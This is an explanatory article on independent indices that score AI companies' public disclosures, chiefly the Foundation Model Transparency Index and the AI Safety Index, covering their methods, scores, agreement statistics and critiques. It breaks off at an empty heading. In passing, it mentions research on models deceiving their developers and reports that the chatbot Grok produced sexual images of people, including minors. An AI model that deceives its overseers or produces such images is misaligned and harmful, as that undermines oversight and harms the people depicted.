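# Independent indices that score AI developers' disclosures

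## What the indices score and why they exist

An index of AI developers' disclosures is a score, either a number or a letter grade, for how much a company tells the public about its AI models and its safety work. University researchers and non-profit organisations produce these indices. They score companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, which build foundation models: large general-purpose systems that power chatbots, image generators and a growing share of business software. One of them, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, dates from 2023 and gives each company up to 100 points. In its edition of December 2025 the average company earned about 40. (An edition is one published round of an index, with its own companies, questions and cut-off date.)

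The indices score developers' disclosures, meaning anything a company makes public about its models or practices. Much of this information appears in model cards, also called system cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its properties, tests and safeguards. Some companies also publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The rest comes from research papers, terms of use and survey answers. Companies still decide most of what goes into these documents, so two documents rarely cover the same topics.

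### One fact, three companies

One example is the computing power a company uses for training, the process in which a model learns from data. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. In the *IBM Transparency Report*, a questionnaire the company answered for Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), IBM estimated that training its model Granite 3.0 8B took 5.66 × 10²³ FLOPs. It calculated this by multiplying 6.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per hour on each graphics chip by 832,102 chip-hours.

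AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, did not disclose its training compute in 2025, though it had reported 6.00 × 10²³ FLOPs a year earlier (Wan, Klyman et al., *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company said it would give no details of training compute, hardware, model size or data. Two years later, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* listed the training compute of the company's o3 model as "Not disclosed".

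Other estimates depend on the compute figure. The index team's example answer on energy use starts from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, applies a rate of 3.74 × 10²¹ FLOPs per megawatt-hour for one type of chip, and arrives at roughly 10⁴ megawatt-hours. An outsider can make the same rough calculation with IBM's figure. Applied to AI21's 2024 compute, the example rate yields about 160 megawatt-hours, while AI21 itself reported 570 to 760. Different hardware may explain much of the gap. An energy estimate based only on compute could therefore be wrong by a factor of four, but outsiders can't make even that estimate without the compute figure.

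### From documents to a score

Bommasani and colleagues borrowed their method from the social sciences, where the United Nations Development Programme ranks countries by its Human Development Index and the organisation Ranking Digital Rights ranks companies. They say a composite index adds up many small things that a person can check in order to measure something too broad to observe directly.

The team first fixes a set of questions, called indicators, and writes a rule for what earns the point on each. It then scores every company on all of them. To earn the point for training compute, a company must give a figure to at least one significant digit, explain how it measured the compute, and cover every stage of training the final model. A separate indicator covers compute including experiments. IBM's answer there was 5.30 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for the whole Granite 3.0 family, about nine times its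 figure for the single model. Without fixed wording, two companies could both answer honestly and give figures that far apart. Scorers still use discretion, and they gave IBM the point for a Granite 3.0 figure although they were assessing Granite 3.3.

Next, the team gathers documents. Seven companies, including IBM and OpenAI, answered the 2025 questions in reports they prepared themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the team compiled the reports from public sources, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

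The next step is coding, which means reading documents against fixed rules and recording the result as data. This takes judgement, even when each item is scored yes or no. One indicator concerns how a company acquired its training data, and the rule lists the possible methods. Amazon named licensing, crawling the web, synthetic generation and human annotation, and received the point in Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*. Google replied that it used most of the methods common in the industry and described the kinds of data that resulted. It received a 0 in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. OpenAI mentioned public information from the internet, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers. That comes fairly close to naming methods on the list, but the scorers found the answer unclear and also gave it a 0. Other scorers might have given it the point. As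 a check, two members of the team score every item separately and report their inter-rater agreement, the share of items to which both gave the same score.

Last, the team adds up the points, which loses some information. Every indicator counts the same, so IBM earned as much for naming its web crawler as for disclosing its training compute. AI21 Labs disclosed nothing about its compute but still finished in the top three of thirteen with 66 points. Openly refusing to disclose compute scores zero, the same as leaving the field empty. But a company whose contract forbids it to publish what it pays for licensed data earns the point for that indicator by saying so, as IBM did for one supplier.

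Some teams use a rubric instead of points. A rubric is a written scale that sets out what a document must contain to earn each score. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Ireland, compares companies' public summaries of their training data with a template. In *Nova 2 Lite*, on an Amazon model, its reviewers found no explicit list of large public datasets. They gave the summary 71.93% for transparency and 62.3% for usefulness, a C+ on both counts, though the decimals deserve little weight.

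### Why outsiders keep score

Bommasani and colleagues started from the history of social media, where companies kept quiet about how they moderated content and shared user data. They link that silence to the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar and the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Foundation models seemed to be heading the same way, and in 2023 hardly anyone had evidence of which developers were transparent about what. Wan and colleagues argue that the field has many benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, but very few measures of the companies that decide what to build and release.

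Companies often reply that such information is proprietary, or that publishing it would help competitors and endanger the public. Bommasani and colleagues answered that these concerns do not cancel the risks the same companies acknowledge. That is reasonable, but it leaves the drawbacks of disclosure unmeasured, and two years later Wan and colleagues still listed them among their open questions. The transparency index cannot deduct points for information that a company would have done better to withhold.

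The scorers also want to change the practices they measure. Bommasani and colleagues scored companies to promote responsible business practices. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, includes recommendations for each company alongside the grades.

### Transparency, openness, practice and outcome

Readers can easily read too much into a disclosure score because four different things have similar names. Transparency means that information about a company's practices is public. Openness means that a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are public, so anyone can download and run it. Safety practice is what the company does, including which tests it runs, which safeguards it installs, and who inside it can stop a release. Safety outcome is what then happens in the world.

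Developers that release their models' weights don't necessarily score well on transparency. Meta, which releases its weights, scored 31 points according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers that also release theirs, scored 32 and 26 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Writer, which sells access to its model but keeps the weights private, finished in the top three. Open developers score higher on average only because of IBM and AI21 Labs. Without those two, they average 30 points, compared with roughly 35 for the eight closed developers. Developers that publish weights also often withhold details of their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI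 requires.

The gap between transparency and practice is harder to see from outside. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with Google's promises, under a G7 code and at a May 2024 summit in Seoul, to publish what its models can and cannot do. Google told the magazine that it had tested the model before release. If so, it had not disclosed that testing, and nobody outside the company could check it. Google later published a six-page card, which a policy expert quoted by Fortune called "meager". Google denied that it had gone back on its commitments.

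Companies can also publish safety policies that they don't fully put into practice. A company earns a point on the transparency index for disclosing its risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which it commits to act. But the Future of Life Institute found that xAI has no procedure linking a threshold breach to a decision about release, so its thresholds aren't binding. The institute also judged the stated commitments of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI to be an unreliable proxy for their actual safety practices. However, its reviewers relied mainly on public material and a company survey, so they were grading those practices from the outside.

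The indices are even further from measuring outcomes. *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and that the average transparency score fell from 58 to 40. These figures don't show that the two changes are linked. The article attributes the rise in incidents to wider use of AI and more cases reaching public records. More transparency might even raise the count, since a company earns a point for disclosing misuse of its model, and a database can more easily pick up incidents that companies have made public.

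### The kinds of instrument

Five kinds of instrument make AI developers' disclosures comparable. Their dates matter because models change fast. The December 2025 transparency index, for example, covers companies' flagship models as of May 2025. It still seems to be the newest edition, since *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, described the index in October as being in its third edition.

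| Kind | Who makes it | What they read | How they score | Last appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no coding | University researchers (Foundation Model Transparency Index) | Company-prepared reports, or public documents that the team collects | One point or none on each of 100 indicators, then a sum | December 2025 |
| Expert grading | Future of Life Institute (AI Safety Index) | Public documents and a company survey | Seven experts give grades from A to F in six domains, then an average | July 2026 |
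| Rubrics for safety frameworks | Researchers outside the companies | Published safety frameworks | A written scale for each element | Separate studies, no fixed editions |
| Trackers of promises | Researchers, non-profits, journalists | Public pledges and the documents that should follow from them | Whether the company kept each promise | No fixed editions |
| Coding by machine | The transparency index team, as an aid | Company websites, model cards, papers, code repositories | An AI agent searches for evidence on each indicator and people check what it finds | December 2025 |

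Governments also receive scores of this kind through international assessments, such as the International AI Safety Report, in which experts from many countries weigh the evidence on AI. The experts work mostly from published research and have no power to inspect a private company's training runs or test logs. International bodies largely depend on the information developers volunteer. Under the G7's Hiroshima process, companies can answer a common questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers. One question is how the company defines and classifies AI risks. OpenAI answered by pointing to its own Preparedness Framework in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), while Amazon opened its report of the same title (2025) by limiting its answers to its Nova models. Both companies answered in their own prose, and comparing the two reports takes a good deal of reading.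 To compare companies, an assessment therefore has to rely on secondary evidence, meaning sources that report or summarise other sources. This includes disclosure indices, whose scorers have already read the companies' documents and rated them.

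## Yes-or-no coding: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has had three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The paper on the 2025 edition, by Wan and colleagues, has since appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

### A hundred questions

Each of the 100 indicators has a name, a one-sentence definition, notes on what satisfies it and an example of a good answer. Wan and colleagues put 34 of them under "upstream", which covers the data, computing power, code and money that go into a model. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its design, abilities and risks, and how the company releases it. The remaining 36, under "downstream", cover what happens once people use the model.

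The team also sorts the indicators into topics of very different sizes. Data acquisition has 12 indicators, which cover, for example, the five largest sources of licensed data and the instructions given to people who write training examples. Accountability has three, which cover whether some body reviews the model before release, how the company protects whistleblowers, and what it has promised governments.

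Any company would be uncomfortable answering some of these questions, such as what its five largest government contracts for use of the model are, how it divides computing power among its teams, and how much the training data overlap with the tests whose results it advertises. The overlap matters because a model that has already seen the test questions can score well without having the ability being tested.

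For 2025, the team kept nine indicators unchanged, revised 36 and added 55. A five-member advisory board, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, reviewed the new list, as did several AI researchers outside the team.

The 2025 version limits some questions to the largest items. The first edition had an indicator on the wages a developer pays for data labour, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). The 2025 version asks about pay, location and labour protections together, but only for the five largest sources of human-made data. Companies had disclosed nothing on several topics, and the team hoped they would answer a narrower question.

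### From 23 companies to 13 scores

In late April 2025 the team asked 23 companies with prominent models to report on their own practices. Bommasani and colleagues note on the index's website that seven (30%) agreed, compared with 74% a year earlier. Zhipu AI and Stability AI never replied. 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said this sort of transparency didn't suit a business that sells to other businesses, and a third said its staff were too busy.

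The team then scored six companies that had not submitted reports. It chose xAI and Anthropic because they work at the technical frontier, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney to represent image models, and Mistral to represent Europe. Microsoft and Nvidia also sent no reports, but they have no scores because the team did not choose them, while xAI has one of the two lowest scores. The published average covers thirteen companies that volunteered or that the team selected, and it could easily have been different with a few other companies.

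The seven companies that volunteered had four weeks to answer all 100 indicators and could request up to two more. For the other six, the team searched company websites, model cards, research papers, code repositories and filings with regulators. A Chinese-speaking member handled documents that DeepSeek and Alibaba had not published in English, and an AI agent ran a parallel search. Only a company's own publications counted, so a press report about a licensing deal earned no points. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest.

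The pairs of scorers disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 items (100 indicators for each of 13 companies) and discussed those until they agreed on a score. Each company then received its scored report, with reasons, and had a week to respond. Many kept emailing and meeting with the team well after that.

In these replies, companies clarified, corrected or updated an average of 18.9 answers, which raised their scores by an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19. Wan and colleagues don't say which companies the averages cover, but they are probably the seven that wrote their own reports. A total gain of 68 points across seven companies averages 9.71, while 13 whole-number changes cannot produce that average. The seven finished with an average score of 54, so they would have started at about 44.

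Some of that gain must come from corrected mistakes, and some comes from information that a company published only because the team asked for it. The average doesn't separate the two. Either way, a company with staff to spare for the exchange does better, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend heavily on how much effort companies put in.

### One indicator from wording to point

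The indicator on data retention and deletion covers whether a developer discloses its policy for keeping and deleting users' data. To earn the point, a company must explain whether and how it removes a user's data from its training data when that user asks for deletion, because it could erase a conversation from the user's account and still train on a copy. With a more lenient standard, nearly every company could earn the point, since almost any company with a chatbot has a privacy policy.

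Wan and colleagues found no such explanation in the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, among others. Anthropic came closer, but its policy left unclear how a deletion request affects the data for models already in training or trained later. It scored zero for this, despite extensive contact between its staff and the team during the scoring. OpenAI described its policy well enough to get the point.

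A couple of extra sentences on a privacy page could probably change that zero to a one, which is typical of the index. Because a company knows exactly what to add, the indicator is useful for pushing it to disclose more, but one point can rest on a small difference in wording. The index scores the published policy and doesn't test whether OpenAI deletes anything.

It was OpenAI's only point out of five on usage data. Anthropic earned three of the other four points. Wan and colleagues call the company a leader on this topic because it published findings from a million consumer conversations.

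### The scores

The average for 2025 is 40.69 out of 100. The three highest scorers average 78, the next seven 36, and the bottom three 15.

| Company | Model scored | Who wrote the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Index team | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Company | 41 |
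| Amazon | Nova Premier | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Index team | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Index team | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Index team | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Index team | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Index team | 14 |

Wan and colleagues give two scores each for Anthropic and Meta. In a passage on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, Anthropic has 43 and Meta 28, but elsewhere they have 46 and 31. The higher pair is correct. With it, the thirteen scores total 529 and average 40.69, whereas the lower pair gives an average of 40.23.

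Two other checks support the correction. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same score on 85 indicators. Of the other 15, Anthropic alone earned 13 and OpenAI alone earned two, so Anthropic's total is 11 points above OpenAI's 35, or 46. Meta's points on the fifteen largest topics already add up to 31, so its total cannot be 28. The correction also puts Meta in ninth place, behind DeepSeek, while the passage on the Forum puts it in eighth.

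IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. Of the five points it missed, two went to no company: one for measuring the overlap between training data and tests, and one for letting outsiders reproduce the evaluation of a model's safeguards. At the other end, xAI earned 14 points: four for release, three for its acceptable use policy (the rules on what customers may do with the model), three for how the model should behave, two for safeguards for customers, one for capabilities and one for naming who supplies its computing power. Every company got the points for publishing terms of use and a log of changes, which most software firms do anyway. Wan and colleagues point out that terms of use also help a company defend itself in court. A score in the teens is therefore close to what a company earns just by selling software in the normal way.

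Companies were weakest on the upstream indicators, averaging 9.2 points out of 34. They averaged 13.8 out of 30 on the model indicators and 17.8 out of 36 on the downstream ones. Wan and colleagues also break the results down by topic, leaving out four small topics.

| Topic | Indicators | Average share of points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 5 | 15% |
| Usage data | 5 | 25% |
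| Computing power | 9 | 26% |
| Impact | 7 | 29% |
| How the company acquired data | 12 | 31% |
| Risks | 5 | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model | 5 | 37% |
| Basic facts about the model | 4 | 38% |
| Access to the model | 4 | 40% |
| Capabilities | 4 | 40% |
| Monitoring after release | 7 | 43% |
| Rules for model behaviour | 4 | 67% |
| Release | 8 | 69% |
| Acceptable use policy | 5 | 69% |
| Safeguards for customers | 5 | 75% |

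Eight companies scored zero on the properties of their training data, which include its size and languages. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals. Ten companies published nothing on the environmental impact of training. Meta reported emissions of 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent based on the location of its electricity supply, but zero after counting its purchases of renewable energy.

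Twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three published evidence that their safeguards work. Companies have a commercial reason to advertise capabilities, and Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risks could expose them to lawsuits.

The top-scoring disclosures also cover models far smaller than the largest. Wan and colleagues note that companies are most secretive about compute for the models that outside estimates rank among the most compute-intensive. Knowing almost everything about Granite is valuable, but it doesn't make up for the missing information about Gemini or Claude.

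The paper also compares groups of companies, and these comparisons need more careful interpretation than the individual scores. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses average 68 points, the seven that serve both businesses and consumers average 30, and the two consumer companies average 22.5. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risk and therefore want to know more about it. That's plausible, and IBM advertises its models on this basis. But all four business-focused companies also wrote their own reports, while only two of the seven mixed companies did, so the data can't separate the effect of having business customers from the effect of writing a report.

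Another of these comparisons does not hold up when recalculated. Wan and colleagues report average scores of 46.4 for established technology firms and 35.6 for startups. They list xAI among the established firms, but the 46.4 average is correct only if xAI is left out of that group. With xAI included, the averages are 41.0 and 40.4, a gap too small to need explaining. The comparison covers only thirteen companies, so putting one in the wrong group can create an apparent difference.

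Wan and colleagues argue that companies' own choices explain the scores better than industry-wide pressures do, because IBM earned all 34 upstream points while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. The spread shows that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business. It is weaker evidence of why companies disclose as much or as little as they do, because IBM, which sells a small open model to cautious corporate buyers, has much less to lose from disclosure than a company that faces copyright suits or treats its computing clusters as a competitive advantage.

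### How far two scorers agree

The two scorers gave the same answer on 1,162 of the 1,300 items (89.4%), up from about 85% in both earlier editions. Raw agreement overstates how well the rules work because scorers would often agree by chance. Most items in the index are zeros, so two scorers who gave out few points, at random, would still both mark zero on many items.

Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for chance agreement. Suppose each of two scorers awards a point on a share *p* of the items. They would both award it by chance with probability *p*² and both withhold it with probability (1 − *p*)². The sum is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. It is 0 when the scorers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

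Wan and colleagues report raw agreement but not kappa, so calculating kappa requires an estimate of *p*. Based on the final scores, *p* is 0.41. It was lower when the two scorers did their work, because the companies had not yet replied. If all thirteen companies had started 9.71 points below their final scores, *p* would have been 0.31, and it is unlikely to have been lower.

With *p* at 0.41, chance agreement is 0.168 + 0.348 = 0.516, and kappa is (0.894 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) = 0.78. With *p* at 0.31, chance agreement is 0.572 and kappa is 0.75. So the scorers achieved at least three quarters of the possible improvement over chance agreement. The same calculation with the final averages of the earlier editions gives about 0.68 for 2023 and 0.70 for 2024, which suggests that the 2025 team applied its rules more consistently.

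Two scorers can also agree on many items because both can see that IBM discloses nearly everything and xAI almost nothing. Calculating chance agreement separately for each company, from its final score, raises the average from 52% to 62% and lowers kappa to about 0.72, which is still good for a scale with so many items that call for judgement.

Kappa measures agreement between two people on the same team who apply the same rules to the same report. If the report misses a document, both scorers will wrongly give a zero. This is a real possibility, since the AI agent found additional material on an average of 13 indicators per company for the six reports that the team compiled. If a company makes a false statement in the right format, both will wrongly give a one. Colleagues who wrote the rules together may also share a reading that an outsider would reject. To test that, someone outside the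 team would have to rescore a sample of the items.

The scorers' disagreements, an average of 10.6 per company, give some idea of how seriously to take small gaps in the ranking. If a different pair of scorers had settled each one by tossing a coin, a company's score would typically move by one or two points and seldom by more than three. Google's 41 and Amazon's 39 are therefore effectively the same score, as are DeepSeek's 32 and Meta's 31. The 11-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is too large to attribute to the scorers. The companies' replies moved scores by almost 10 points on average, so how fully a company answers the team affects its score more than which two people do the scoring.

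### Disputes over what earns a point

The most obvious objection to the index is that its indicators differ in importance but all count the same. In effect, the number of indicators the team wrote on a topic sets that topic's weight. In 2025 the team merged three older topics (risks, limitations and trustworthiness) into one with five indicators, while data acquisition has 12. Disclosures about data acquisition therefore count more than twice as much as those on the merged topic.

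Weighting the topics equally has little effect on the overall ranking. Wan and colleagues also publish each company's average across the fifteen topics in the table above, which gives a topic with four indicators as much weight as one with twelve. On this average, IBM's score drops from 95 to 93 and Anthropic's rises from 46 to 52. Amazon overtakes Google, Meta overtakes DeepSeek, xAI narrowly overtakes Midjourney, and no other companies change places.

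Writer's total score is 26 points higher than Anthropic's and 37 higher than OpenAI's. But on the ten indicators that cover risks and the safeguards built into the model, Writer earned four points, while Anthropic and OpenAI each earned seven. For judging how much a company discloses about safety, those ten indicators are more useful than the total.

Critics can also object that the index rewards disclosures nobody can use, and the team largely agrees. Under the old rules, a company earned a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. Wan and colleagues now say it isn't useful to learn that a language model is capable of "text generation". Seven companies met the 2025 indicator, which requires companies to disclose the capabilities they deliberately improved in post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour.

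The team also tightened its rule on reproducible evaluations. A company must now publish the code and the prompts, meaning the exact inputs it gave the model. Only AI21 Labs and IBM met this requirement for capability evaluations, and only IBM met it for risk evaluations.

A yes-or-no score still hides differences in detail. IBM and Writer each earned one point for disclosing what their models cost. IBM reported $10 million, split into $4 million for data processing and $2 million each for preliminary experiments, the final training run and the work after it. Writer reported "around" 7 to 8 million, most of it for compute.

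In 2025 the team supplied example answers for the first time. These have made reports easier to compare, but they also show companies what a passing answer looks like, and almost every IBM answer copies the example's format. The team may want companies to do this, but it means that part of a high score reflects skill at filling in the form.

The rule on information held by someone else is harder to judge. A developer that rents its computing power may not know how much energy the training took, since only the cloud provider has the meter readings. After talking to companies, the team decided to award the point if the developer says that it lacks the information and names the party that has it. No company published detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model, but this rule helped Writer earn all five points on that topic, including the one for the amount of usage. Writer and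 IBM, which sell to businesses, had disclosed that their customers hold much of this information.

One argument for the rule is that a company that honestly says it doesn't have the data, and says who does, has made a real disclosure that helps regulators know where to look. Another is that without the rule, the index would penalise companies for their business model. But a reader who sees a perfect score on usage data would expect to find some usage data. The rule also favours companies that sell through others over those that run their own chatbot and know how much people use it but don't disclose it. It therefore probably explains a small part of the business-focused companies' lead.

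Other companies dispute the zeros they get for declining to answer. Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary for 27 indicators. Amazon acknowledged that it doesn't publish the information for 33, and Google did the same for 30, sometimes giving specific reasons. On compute, Google argued that the number of operations, combined with the model's size and a summary of its data, could help competitors and attackers work out its methods.

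Wan and colleagues answer a related worry by pointing to the indicator on protection against theft of model weights. Eight companies earned that point without apparent harm, including Google and Anthropic, which cite security as a reason not to disclose other information. This answer holds for that indicator, which asks for little detail. It doesn't settle the argument about compute, because IBM and Writer, the two companies that disclosed their compute, don't build models on Google's scale.

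People who build open models criticized the index sharply. Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) published *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* in the same month as the first edition, on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that develops such models. They argued that the index was presented as a measure of foundation models' transparency but measured how well a company documents a commercial product. They thought it misleading and harmful to the progress that others had made. Nathan Lambert, who also ran the critique in his newsletter Interconnects (2023), defined transparency as "openness in good faith" and complained that the index used a definition chosen to suit technology companies.

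Much of this still applies to the 2025 list. Releasing a model's weights earns one point, as does describing how the company organises its staff. A research group could publish its weights, code and data and still miss many of the 36 downstream points, because it has no corporate customers, no government contracts and no statistics on how it enforces its usage policy.

But in the first edition, in 2023, three of the four companies that scored well above the average were scored on open models: Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI. Open releases tend to come with a technical paper that contains answers to many of the upstream questions.

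The 2025 edition moves some way towards the critics' position. Wan and colleagues describe the index as a measure of AI companies, exclude non-profit and academic developers on the ground that their practices naturally differ, and treat openness and transparency separately. They added indicators for releasing code that would let outsiders reproduce the model's development, and they thank Lambert for reviewing the new indicators. They also kept the commercial questions and added new ones on corporate users and government contracts. That is consistent if the index is about companies, in which case the critics described it fairly accurately, though its name still refers to models.

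### The team's own interests

Wan and colleagues publish a conflict-of-interest statement covering all eight team members, and they say they deliberately took a broad view of what counts as a conflict. Four members report links to large AI developers. Kevin Klyman, a lead author, started a job at Google in October 2025. According to the statement, the team had finalised all scores before then, he took no further part, and Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until December 2020. Shayne Longpre interned at Google in 2022 and 2024. Percy Liang was a postdoc at Google in 2011 and 2012, consulted for Microsoft until May 2023, and co-founded Together AI, which runs open models for customers. The other four report no ties to the companies they scored.

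The institutional ties are closer. The index belongs to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which is part of the university's institute for human-centred AI. Both have relationships with many of the companies in the index, including partnerships with Google and IBM. The statement says that these did not affect the methods, scoring or results. IBM came first by 23 points, so that claim is worth checking.

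The scores show no clear sign of favouritism. Google, the other partner named, scored 41, almost exactly the average, and got no points for usage data or basic facts about its model. More usefully, Stanford CRFM has collected all thirteen reports in one place, so sceptics can check IBM's answers against the rules.

The paper mentions two further interests outside the statement. Bommasani, who leads the index, was also one of the thirteen independent experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The paper reports that companies that signed the code score 11.2 points higher on average than those that didn't, and the team aligned its indicators with the EU's template for summaries of training data. The AI agent that helped search for documents ran on Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the six companies it searched.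 The team says that no AI system determined any published score.

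## Grades from expert panels: the AI Safety Index

For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, experts grade each company on a file of evidence instead of awarding yes-or-no points. Besides disclosures, the file includes lawsuits, lobbying, military contracts and the results of outside tests, so the grades partly reflect what companies do. The institute has published four editions since November 2024, and its website lists the Summer 2026 edition, from July 2026, as the latest.

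### How the institute arrives at a grade

The institute picks companies mainly by how capable their models are. For Summer 2026 it looked at Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, on 11 April, considered which companies were still investing in new models, and included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that day, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing in advanced research. Mistral, from France, is new to the list.

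The 37 indicators fall into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers judge |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and outside checks on those tests |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company's policy identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who is responsible |
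| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published rules for models, voluntary commitments, incident reports, positions on AI laws |

The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two to Current Harms, on major safety incidents and military use. For safety frameworks, it borrowed SaferAI's list; SaferAI is a non-profit that rates the same documents. The 37 indicators have no rules for earning points and are more like headings under which the institute's staff collect facts.

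The staff collected evidence published up to 3 June 2026, including system cards, research papers, policies, interviews and testimony. They also used press reports, which the transparency index team excludes. A newspaper investigation can therefore lower a company's grade by revealing a practice the company has never mentioned.

To fill gaps, the institute emailed each company a survey on 20 April. The stated total is 35 questions, although the four parts in the table of contents add up to 34. Sixteen concern whistleblowing. Others cover outside testing before release, the use of new models inside the company, and safety teams. New wording covers whether outside testers have financial, governance or commercial ties to the company whose model they test. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't. This was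 the first time since the first edition that xAI had failed to reply.

All this goes into grading sheets, one for each domain. Each sheet explains why each indicator matters, quotes related laws, and sets out the evidence for the nine companies side by side. It ends with a form for each company's letter grade and comments, followed by a short scale. For governance, an A requires "clear, enforceable accountability across all levels", a C requires "basic accountability mechanisms", and an F means that no credible framework exists. Reviewers decide for themselves what counts as "clear" or "basic".

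Seven people graded the Summer 2026 edition:

- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley
- David Krueger, a machine learning researcher in Montreal
- Tegan Maharaj, who works on responsible AI at HEC Montréal
- Sharon Li, a computer scientist at Wisconsin-Madison
- Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing
- Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford and is new to the panel
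- Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation

Each reviewer grades only the domains that match their expertise. The institute sets no weights within a domain, so reviewers can stress what they consider most critical. It then averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, and averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Information Sharing, with ten indicators, therefore counts as much as Existential Safety, with four.

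Meta's governance grade shows how expert reviewers can weigh evidence that yes-or-no coding can't. Its whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well on quality, but the reviewers also read that Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that bars a former employee from criticising the company, and they marked Meta down to a D+ for governance. A scorer who checked only whether a policy existed would have had to give Meta credit for it.

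### The Summer 2026 grades

In the Future of Life Institute's grades for the five domains other than Information Sharing, Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, and Mistral came last with 0.33.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B |
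| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F |

Existential Safety received the lowest grades. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit safety strategy and earned their marks through published research and support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

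In Risk Assessment, the reviewers praised the breadth of OpenAI's tests and Anthropic's work on whether models deceive their developers. They also found that no company had run a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people cause harm, on the model under review. Almost none had let an independent party review its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using its model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it.

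Evidence from outside the companies matters most in the Current Harms domain, because independent groups run the benchmarks. Alibaba Cloud did better on these benchmarks than reviewers expected. xAI failed the domain after reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of people, including minors.

### Information Sharing

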